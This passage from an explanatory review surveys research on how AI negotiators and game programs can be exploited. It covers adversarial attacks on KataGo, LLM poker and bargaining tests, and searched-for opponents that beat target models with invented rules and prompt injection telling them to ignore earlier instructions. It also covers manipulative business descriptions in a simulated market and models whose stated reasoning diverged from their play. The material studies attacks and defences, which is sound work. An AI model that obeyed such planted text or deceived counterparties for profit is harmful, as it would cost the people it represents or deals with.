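Before training, the buyer behaved much as Ankit would expect. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product, it opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, called that its best offer, and got the product for $30. Its average reward across the test products rose from 0.01 to 0.77. The best of the other models, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, averaged 0.40. The trained buyer also did better than the other models against sellers who begged or insulted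 it, but it earned only 0.12 against a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything.

Outcome-based training can evidently stop models from conceding early. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training on example dialogues made models concede too much in one bargaining task, and later training on outcomes selected among the behaviours they had learned. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* reports that a seller trained on economic results earned more than leading models, including against buyers with unfamiliar bargaining styles.

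None of this shows that the trained models are hard to exploit. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their buyer against a seller with a fixed policy, so at best the buyer learned a best response to that policy, just as always folding is a best response to honest bettors. The buyer then did well against GPT-5.4 as a seller, earning 0.41 compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer, so at least some of what it learned applied beyond the seller it trained against. But no seller in the tests had optimised its tactics against the buyer. Training against opponents that do so is a separate remedy.

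A second objection is that models can adapt within a conversation, since they normally read the earlier messages before each reply. Ankit says that a model cannot adjust to probing because it does not observe the probing as it happens. When the models tested by Tewolde and colleagues could see a co-player's past moves, however, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against one that had just defected. This evidence only partly answers Ankit, because an open defection is much easier to recognise than a casual question about delivery dates meant to test the buyer's urgency.

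*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in turning knowledge of the other side into a bargaining strategy. Negotiating agents that were told what the other side valued used this information accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. These models met Ankit's second requirement but had trouble with the fourth, which he thought good instructions could handle.

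His claim about intelligence looks too strong. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain bargaining, more capable models obtained more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In the tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's reward only from 0.35 to 0.40, while outcome-based training raised a much smaller model's reward well above that. Capability seems to help, but less than relevant feedback does. Neither study measured how capable models fare against an opponent that has learned their habits.

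Ankit accepts that people can be exploited too, but argues that, unlike models, they learn from it over a career. His essay offers no data on whether a model or a human buyer loses more to a practised seller, which a company choosing between them would want to know.

The essay's editor raises a different doubt in a footnote. He sees no functional difference between collaborative and adversarial situations in the need to model other minds. Ankit's own example supports him, since the overloaded designer is a colleague. But the betting game shows that the same understanding calls for different behaviour when interests conflict. If the two players shared their winnings, the bettor would have no reason to bluff and the other player could believe every bet. Because their interests conflict, the other player has to call some bets, unpredictably. A system trained on cooperative data could therefore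 learn to understand people without learning when to doubt them.

### More than two players, or gains for both sides

No bettor can win more than 0.75 per hand from a player who follows the equilibrium policy in the betting game. The bettor can't gain by abandoning their own equilibrium strategy, and because the game is zero-sum, the player loses only what the bettor wins and so can't do worse either.

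The reasoning fails when both sides can gain from a deal. Suppose two firms divide 100 units by naming shares simultaneously. If the shares add up to 100 or less, each firm gets what it named; otherwise both get nothing. Both firms naming 50 is an equilibrium, and so is one naming 70 and the other 30. But if one names 70 and the other 50, each is playing an equilibrium strategy, yet the shares add up to 120 and both get nothing. This mismatch can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee the same amount.

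A strategy can also be safe and still earn little. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma never gets less than 1 point, but two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the game is zero-sum. In one such game, each player names one of the others, and any two who name each other collect 1 unit apiece from the third. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them agree to name each other, the third loses 2 units every round whatever it does. Political parties can do this to a rival by forming a coalition, and two sellers can do it to a buyer by agreeing on what to say. The poker program Pluribus, Ankit's model of unreadable play, faced several opponents at once and so had no such guarantee.

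Most bargaining and politics falls outside the two-player zero-sum case. Tewolde and colleagues note that in such games, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a particular population of agents. In a version of their shared-pool game where players could sign contracts, Qwen-30B ranked second when all six models were equally common. After a simulation in which users switched to whichever models earned more, Qwen-30B ranked second from last against the resulting population.

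A negotiator can still guarantee itself at least the value of its outside option against any opponent by refusing every deal worth less. A buyer who keeps to a $56 limit can't be talked into paying $60, but in theory a good seller could get $56 every time.

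## Go and poker programs tested against opponents built to beat them

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy exists, but with about 10^172 possible positions, nobody can calculate that strategy or a Go program's exploitability. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the program and count how often the opponent wins. This win rate is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more often.

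In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how play might continue. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

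### An adversary trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo so that it couldn't learn from its losses, then trained a second program to beat it. This adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. A random player would almost always lose to KataGo, so training began against early, weak versions. As the adversary's win rate rose, the researchers moved on to stronger versions and let KataGo search more.

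The first weakness involved the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. An adversary learned to get KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test. When they trained another adversary against the repaired version, it found a different way to win, which they call the cyclic attack.

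In this attack, the adversary places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones join up into a ring, which the adversary gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo's network evaluates the danger wrongly, so the program doesn't rescue the ring in time. The adversary then captures the whole ring by filling the last empty points beside it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

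The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo lost less often with a larger search, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. Because the adversary is not a stronger player overall, its wins point to a specific weakness in KataGo. A single rating of playing strength can't represent these circular results, so ranking KataGo against other strong programs would not have revealed the weakness.

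The adversary also beat programs it had not been trained against, though much less often, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Its look-ahead still predicted KataGo's replies, which kept differing from the ones these programs made.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer by studying the adversarial program's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several leading programs.

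### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go as a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than people, an opponent has few legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn how to stop the cyclic attack. They tested three defences, first against the original adversary and then against adversaries trained further to beat the defended program.

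| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on constructed positions | 0% | 92% |
| Repeated adversarial training | A few per cent at most | 90% |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% | 78% |

The defended programs searched different numbers of positions, so the figures do not show which defence is best.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on constructed positions. He started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary with 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, and it won again with a slight variant of the attack.

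They also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary take two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective against larger searches. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another cyclic adversary then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

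In each of nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the defended KataGo, still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

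Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games against KataGo searching 512 positions per move, using less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing power. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The defence therefore made attacks harder but not impossible.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using only local information, which would fail for a large ring-shaped group. A different architecture therefore seemed promising, and Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players,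 but it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary retrained to beat it.

Wu offers another explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Rings are rare in self-play, so a program gets little practice with them. They also come in a huge number of variations, depending on the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and how many empty points each group has left. Learning to handle one variation doesn't help the program much with the others, so an adversary needs to find only one that works.

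KataGo's opponent in self-play always tried to win, so cooperative data can't explain the weakness. This complicates the view that models lack training against opponents who react. However, the opponent was a copy of KataGo, with the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

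Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They had the original adversary play games starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70 per cent of games and the mixed network in 24 per cent.

That is a real improvement, but nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well until someone trained new adversaries against them. No published Go program appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary.

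### How Pluribus stays hard to read

Researchers have come close to ruling out such weaknesses in one small form of poker. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a strategy for the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. It is so close to equilibrium that they consider the game essentially solved. The six-player game with free bet sizes is much too large for this, and equilibrium strategies no longer guarantee a player anything.

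Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for this larger game (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). It learned by self-play, using counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative action would have earned. It adds this difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and chooses actions with higher regret more often. If calling has a regret of 30, raising has 10 and folding has none, the standard version of the method calls three times in four and raises once in four.

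This training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. It produced a rough plan for the whole game, which Pluribus refines by searching during play. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why the kind of search used in chess would fail in poker. If a program assumes that its opponent will choose each option equally often, always playing rock scores as well as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every time.

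Pluribus therefore plans for every hand it could be holding, not just the one it has, and balances its actions across them. In the betting game described earlier, the bettor hides the strength of their hand by bluffing with half of the losing hands, and Pluribus does the same on a far larger scale. It plays the action planned for its actual cards, but an opponent who sees a large bet can't tell whether the hand is strong.

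In 2019, Pluribus consistently beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Its strategy doesn't adapt to their habits, so a player can't manipulate it by faking a habit early on. This shows that a program can withstand skilled people even in a game where theory doesn't guarantee it. But nobody in that study trained a program against a frozen copy of Pluribus, and KataGo was also far stronger than professionals before anyone trained an adversary against it. Counterfactual regret minimisation may well produce fewer blind spots, because it keeps examining actions the program did not take. Wang, Gleave and colleagues list it among the promising defences for Go, though they note that it is hard to scale to very large games.

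### Language models at the poker table

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight language models, from the small Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4o and o4-mini. The models played Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, and two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their opponents were four conventional poker programs, one of which aimed for equilibrium play. Each pair played 50 games and then replayed them with the seats swapped.

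Every language model lost to the equilibrium program in both games. In Leduc hold'em, the losses over 100 games ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for Qwen2.5-3B. In Texas hold'em, they ranged from 57.5 chips to 323.5. Some of the larger models won against the other programs. In Leduc hold'em, for example, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

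A hundred games is a small sample for poker, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The opponents also weren't built to beat these models. An equilibrium program does not adjust to its opponent's habits, so a program trained against a specific model should win at least as much, apart from luck. The losses are therefore best read as rough minimums.

The models' written reasoning often didn't match their play. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a three and a ten were weak and that it should fold, then raised. Some of the reasoning was also factually wrong. GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Another language model scored how well samples of the reasoning matched the action taken, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, and larger models generally did better.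 A company that checks an AI negotiator by reading its reasoning could therefore approve a sound plan that the negotiator then fails to follow.

Dai and colleagues tried to improve the small model Qwen2.5-7B by training it on about 5,000 expert examples and then rewarding it for moves that an equilibrium program rated highly. In Leduc hold'em, its loss to the equilibrium program fell from 68.5 chips to 34. The model's reasoning sounded more professional and matched its actions better, but still contained many factual mistakes.

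The researchers then trained the same model to consult a solver, a program that calculates the equilibrium action and the strength of the hand. The model's loss to the equilibrium program fell to 3 chips in Leduc hold'em and 5 in Texas hold'em, and it beat the other three programs in both games. This supports the view that protection can come from outside the model, because the solver chose the moves. But a solver needs complete rules and known payoffs, which purchasing negotiations rarely have.

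### Game Arena

Larger tests can separate skill from luck. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle where language models play games against one another. In its poker tournament, ten models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and each pair plays 20,000 hands. The tournament deals every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time, so neither side benefits much from better cards.

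The tournament also lets the models learn about each other. They play in runs of 100 hands, and each model can read the full record of earlier hands. Both players' hidden cards are shown after every hand, even when someone folded, so a model can check whether a bet was a bluff. The models are instructed to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. This is a stronger test than playing against a fixed program, but an opponent that learns only from a 100-hand run is still much weaker than one trained over many games to beat a particular model.

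Game Arena's other new game, Werewolf, adds conversation and lying. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The others, including a seer and a doctor with special powers, try to identify the werewolves through discussion and vote them out. A model can win because it had good teammates or an easy role, so the researchers estimate each model's skill in each role from about 31,000 games.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says the models detected when a player's public claims didn't match the player's votes. The same two models also led the chess ranking, so general ability may help with detecting lies. That would fit the view that more capable models will close the gap.

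Rankings can also hide differences between skills. *Poker Arena* (2026) measured seven leading models on nine aspects of play over 50 tournaments, and four models came first on at least one aspect. Werewolf players also know from the start that someone at the table is lying, so the game doesn't test whether a model can notice a conflict of interest on its own, which Ankit sees as the main obstacle.

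### From games to markets and politics

Games provide unusually clear evidence because researchers can keep a program unchanged, play against it thousands of times and count the wins, whereas a company can't rerun last year's negotiations with a different buyer. Such tests let Wang, Gleave and colleagues show that their repair stopped one attack completely but did not stop another.

The rules of a game also limit what an adversary can do. The Go adversary could only place a stone or pass, while a supplier can say anything. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness is likely to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. But a buyer has options that KataGo lacked, such as refusing a bad deal or asking a manager.

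Even in poker, the goal has to be stated. Game Arena instructs models to maximise their expected winnings, because otherwise a model could reasonably choose to protect its chips. In politics, people often disagree about the goal, so there is no agreed final score to determine who won.

Real opponents also get fewer attempts. The Go adversary trained against a program that never changed or refused to play, while a supplier may send only a few quotes a month and lose the customer if someone notices a trick. These limits offer some protection, but less if the opponent can practise elsewhere. The Go expert learned the cyclic attack from games against a copy of KataGo, then used it on a bot run by someone else.

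## Bargaining and auction experiments with language models

Like the Go adversaries, the opponents in *Profit is the Red Team* were each built to beat a particular target. Wang and colleagues searched for a separate opponent for each of six language models in each of four games. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.)

### Searching for a profitable opponent

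GPT-5.2 played the opponent throughout. Its starting instructions contained the rules, its private costs or values, and the goal of maximising its own payoff. The target model had similar instructions, which stayed fixed. The search program described earlier changed the part of the opponent's instructions about how to talk to the target. In each of five rounds, it wrote three variants of each set of instructions in its pool, tested them against the target and kept the four with the highest average profit.

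That makes at most 60 variants, which is far less effort than training a Go adversary. The opponent then played 20 new games against the target with the best variant and another 20 with its starting instructions. New games were needed because the best variant might just have been lucky during the search. GPT-5.2 was the opponent in both sets of games, so any difference between them comes from the instructions rather than from a stronger model.

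### Losses in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game described earlier, two players with private costs of 30 each have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Their surpluses add up to 40 in any deal, so if the opponent earns more than 40, the target has taken a loss it could have avoided by refusing.

The table shows average surpluses per game.

| Target | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search |
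|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

GPT-5.2's own average was far worse than Kimi-K2's, although it seems to be the most robust target when judged only by the opponent's profit. The two figures in GPT-5.2's row add up to 26 instead of 40, so some of its games must have ended without a deal. Deals in about 13 of the 20 games, with GPT-5.2 losing about 20 units in each, would account for the total. Unlike Kimi-K2, GPT-5.2 sometimes refused, but it gave away much more when it accepted.

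### Auctions, trade and a shared project

In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30. They can exchange messages before each submits one secret bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Before the search, the opponent's average surplus ranged from about 4 to 14, depending on the target, and afterwards it ranged from 17 to 29. The highest surplus came against GPT-OSS-120B, where the opponent paid less than 1 on average for an item worth 30. The target lost no money, because a losing bidder pays nothing, but it could have won the item cheaply by bidding slightly more.

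In the trading game, the opponent wanted to rent a graphics processor for a day. The rental was worth 80 to the opponent and cost the seller 40 to provide. The search raised the opponent's surplus from 18–29 to 37–60. Five of the six sellers lost money on average, although Kimi-K2 lost very little. GPT-OSS-120B rented out the processor for less than 20 on average, under half its cost.

In the last game, two players can fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Each secretly commits a contribution and gets it back if the total falls short of 100. If each pays 50, each gains 20. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent earned the maximum of 70 in every game, so it paid nothing while the target paid the full 100 and lost 30. Against the other five targets, the opponent earned between 30 and 46, compared with 16 to 21 before the search.

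Twenty games is a small sample, but most of these changes are too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for Qwen3-32B in the auction, where the opponent's average rose by only 6.

### Pressure, false rules and planted instructions

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by their wording. Some used ordinary hard bargaining, such as making a very low first offer or citing a cheaper rival supplier or a same-day deadline. Some asked directly for the lowest price the seller would take. In the shared project, opponents invented a cap on what they could contribute. Others posed as officials and described rules that didn't exist, including audits for any price outside an approved range. Nobody had instructed the opponents to lie, but the search kept lies because they were profitable.

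The researchers stress that the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics, which a security filter might let through. However, several groups of messages also contained prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. These messages told the target to ignore its earlier instructions and accept. The average losses combine all the tactics, so they don't show how much a filter for planted instructions would save.

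Many of the lies were about the experiment itself, such as a claim that graders would penalise further haggling. Developers test models so often that models may find such claims plausible. A purchasing agent in real use would have less reason to believe them, but a supplier could easily invent a compliance rule or an industry price band instead.

### Hardening the targets with written rules

Hardening means changing a system after someone finds an attack, so that the attack stops working. Wang and colleagues selected the games in which a target model had lost money or, for auctions, those in which the opponent had earned at least 25. They then had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they put at the top of its instructions without changing the model itself.

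In the ultimatum game, GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus rose from −25 to +7 against the opponent that had beaten it. All six models ended above zero. In the auction, that opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

The hardened models still bargained poorly. Their averages in the ultimatum game ranged from 1.6 to 9.3, while an even split would have given them 20. The rules seem to have helped them avoid terrible deals but not get good ones. A few lines of code that blocked any share below 30 would also have prevented the losses, and no message from the opponent could have overridden that code.

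The main test also used the same opponent before and after the hardening. The repaired version of KataGo passed a similar test, but a newly trained adversary then beat it another way. Wang and colleagues ran new searches against their hardened models but give only preliminary results, without figures. They report that most of the models held up, while a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and repair. It is unclear whether the rules would also make a model reject honest offers, which could cost a company more than an occasional bad deal.

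### The pull of the first price

Experiments without a search help explain why the targets were so easy to move. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first number mentioned. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reported anchoring in an earlier generation of models. It also found that an agent could win considerably more often by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively.

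Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a similar effect in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the grocery negotiations described earlier, five models each played 320 games against copies of themselves. In each round, both sides named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit.

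With all five models, sellers who knew both sides' price limits took less than half of the surplus, and buyers who knew both limits took 32 to 37 per cent. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it.

Suppose a seller would accept $1.50 for a bag of rice and knows that the buyer would pay $2.50. The buyer, who has only a rough idea of the seller's limit, opens at $1.20. The seller could safely wait for a much better offer, but instead lowers its price toward the buyer's offer.

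Cosentino and colleagues found anchoring in a more complicated negotiation. A buyer and a seller had to agree on ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, interior and warranty. Each side cared about some terms more than others. In sedan deals, the final price closely followed the first proposed price and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then told some agents what the other side cared about most. They scored deals from 0 (as good as walking away) to 1 (ideal). When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't.

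A seller that knows the buyer wants a luxury interior should offer it in return for a higher price, but the sellers tended to offer such things without asking for anything back. When the two sides wanted different models or interiors, the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average depending on who gave way. These results come from one language model, Qwen3-235B, though the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

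An opponent would need little skill to exploit either habit. It could open with an extreme price, state what it wants and wait. The searches by Wang and colleagues produced extreme openings that no one had suggested.

### Credulity

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had a language model rate the negotiators from 0 to 4 for honesty and credulity. An honesty score of 1 means being misleading but technically truthful, and 2 means withholding information without lying. A credulity score of 2 means judging claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them. When one side knew more than the other, the informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and the uninformed side averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity.

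When neither side knew the other's limit, the four commercial models were more sceptical, scoring between 1.4 and 1.9. They were most trusting when the counterparty knew their limit, which is when they had most reason for doubt. GPT-5.2 rated the models and was itself one of them, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Trusting negotiators still got better deals in these games. The researchers suggest that the false claims were too weak to change the price, while ambitious offers made without claims escaped scrutiny. A credulity score measured against unskilled liars is therefore a poor guide to how much a model could lose. The seller trained purely for profit could push the buyer into a loss, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, although the reward did not depend on honesty.

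Such an opponent may not be recognizable from its wording. In one example, a model that had learned both roles sent the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers now went beyond the other side's limit.

### Comparisons with equilibrium play and with people

Some researchers judge negotiators against calculated equilibrium strategies. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests language models in auctions, markets and public-goods games simple enough for the equilibria to be calculated exactly. It reports that the models conceded too much, gave way under pressure and often reached inefficient outcomes. Because departing from equilibrium does not lower a player's payoff against some opponents, the study also compared the models' results against rational and adversarial opponents, and concluded that their strategies were exploitable.

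*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The median price was $225,000 for two of the models, $226,300 for the third and $228,500 for the fourth.

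Shah and colleagues then varied how badly each side needed a deal. A seller with several interested buyers should get more than one who has to sell in a recession. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the median price was $225,000 in both cases, and with GPT-4.1-nano it was $235,000 in both. A buyer who had studied GPT-4o-mini could exploit this rigidity by holding out for $225,000 even when the seller had better options, though no opponent in the experiment tried this.

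The models' instructions may explain part of the gap between models and people. Shah and colleagues print the instructions for buyers in strong and weak positions, and both sets give a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's secret minimum. If the buyers in the main comparison had the same target, those that opened at $225,000 were following their instructions.

### Do stronger models bargain better?

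Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that better models negotiate better, whereas Shah and colleagues conclude that they do not. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, negotiated with one another over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Overall, o3 did best, and GPT-3.5 did worst both as a buyer and as a seller. In a separate test of six sizes of the same Qwen model, larger versions got better deals in both roles.

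Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weaker model would cost its user. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, a weaker seller received 9.5 per cent less on average and a weaker buyer paid up to 2 per cent more. These figures come from 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates them.

Shah and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself. If a better model bargains harder as both buyer and seller, the price need not change, because whatever the buyer gains the seller loses. The same was true of the grocery negotiations, where the five models' average payoffs were within 0.01 of one another on a scale where 1 is the whole surplus. Zhu and colleagues paired different models with each other, so a stronger one could profit from a weaker one. Their models also differed far more in ability than the four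 small ones in the house sale.

They also defined success differently. Shah and colleagues treated the midpoint that people reached as the sign of good bargaining. Zhu and colleagues' standard makes a $225,000 sale of the house the best possible result for the buyer and a bad one for the seller.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models realised more surplus for the two sides combined, but this doesn't show which side received it. The paper's benchmark is a pair of fully rational players, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both.

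In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied both the total gains from bargaining and how the models split them. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, using a public ranking of chatbots as the main measure of capability. More capable models increased the joint gains and also took more from weaker counterparts. The effect of a capability gap was more consistent when the models bargained over a treaty than when they divided items or a public budget. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results.

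The studies with mixed opponents are good evidence that stronger models get better deals from weaker ones. Stronger models also make fewer crude mistakes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the small Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8 per cent as a seller. For o3, the figures were under 3 per cent and under 1 per cent.

Some buyers with a budget 20 per cent above the retail price paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid. But on average across all nine models, buyers with large budgets settled for smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points.

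A company gains less from using a stronger model as its buyer if its suppliers use stronger models too. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) warns that exploitable biases and large differences in capability together create the conditions for predatory behaviour. But a model of equal ability can still be dangerous once someone has optimised its tactics. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with ordinary instructions split the surplus almost evenly. After the search rewrote one copy's instructions, that copy earned 39 units per game and the other lost 13.

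## Simulated markets with many AI agents

In a two-player bargaining game, a buyer can only accept or refuse. In a market, it can also go to another seller, which should limit how much any one seller can take. But the buyer then has to find the other sellers, decide which to believe and when to stop looking, and an adversary can exploit each of these steps.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent gets a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, then searches for businesses and messages them. A business's agent answers questions and can send a proposal that lists items and prices. The customer's agent then pays for one of the proposals. The larger version has 100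 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

A customer benefits only if the order meets every requirement. The customer's utility is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the requested items, and F is 1 if everything fits and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $12 on average, a suitable order is worth $24, so paying $10 for it leaves the customer $14 better off. Paying $10 at a restaurant without live music leaves the customer $10 worse off.

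When the search returned only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. With ordinary search results, lengthening the list from three to 100 reduced total utility by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

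### Manipulative descriptions

Bansal and colleagues then tested six versions of a business's description. One was an honest control. Three used ordinary sales tricks: invented awards, invented claims of many happy customers, and a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two contained prompt injection. The milder one was an instruction to customers' agents to always choose this business, and the stronger one was a fake emergency alert claiming that health officials had closed one rival and that the FBI was investigating the others.

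The attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although under the stronger prompt injection Gemini's agents gave the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and false awards and invented popularity also influenced the small models.

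Another small model, Qwen3-14B, paid the dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. A low loss to manipulation is therefore evidence of robustness only if the agent can complete its task.

Sonnet 4.5 showed this resistance in a static test. The researchers wrote the texts in advance, and no business revised its description after seeing which customers it failed to attract. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier transactions. They also did not search for more profitable texts, whereas Wang and colleagues did search for more profitable opponents in the bargaining games.

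### Taking the first offer

The same study found a weakness that appears even without manipulative text. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time, so the model that best resisted the false claims was also among the worst at comparing offers.

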